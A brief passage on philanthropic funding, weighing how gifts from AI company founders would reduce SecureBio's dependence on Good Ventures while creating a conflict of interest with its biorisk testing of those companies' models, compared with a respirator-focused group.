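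Gifts from AI companies' founders would make SecureBio less dependent on Good Ventures but give it a more direct conflict of interest, because it tests those companies' models for biological risk. The same gifts would raise few problems for a group that works on respirators.
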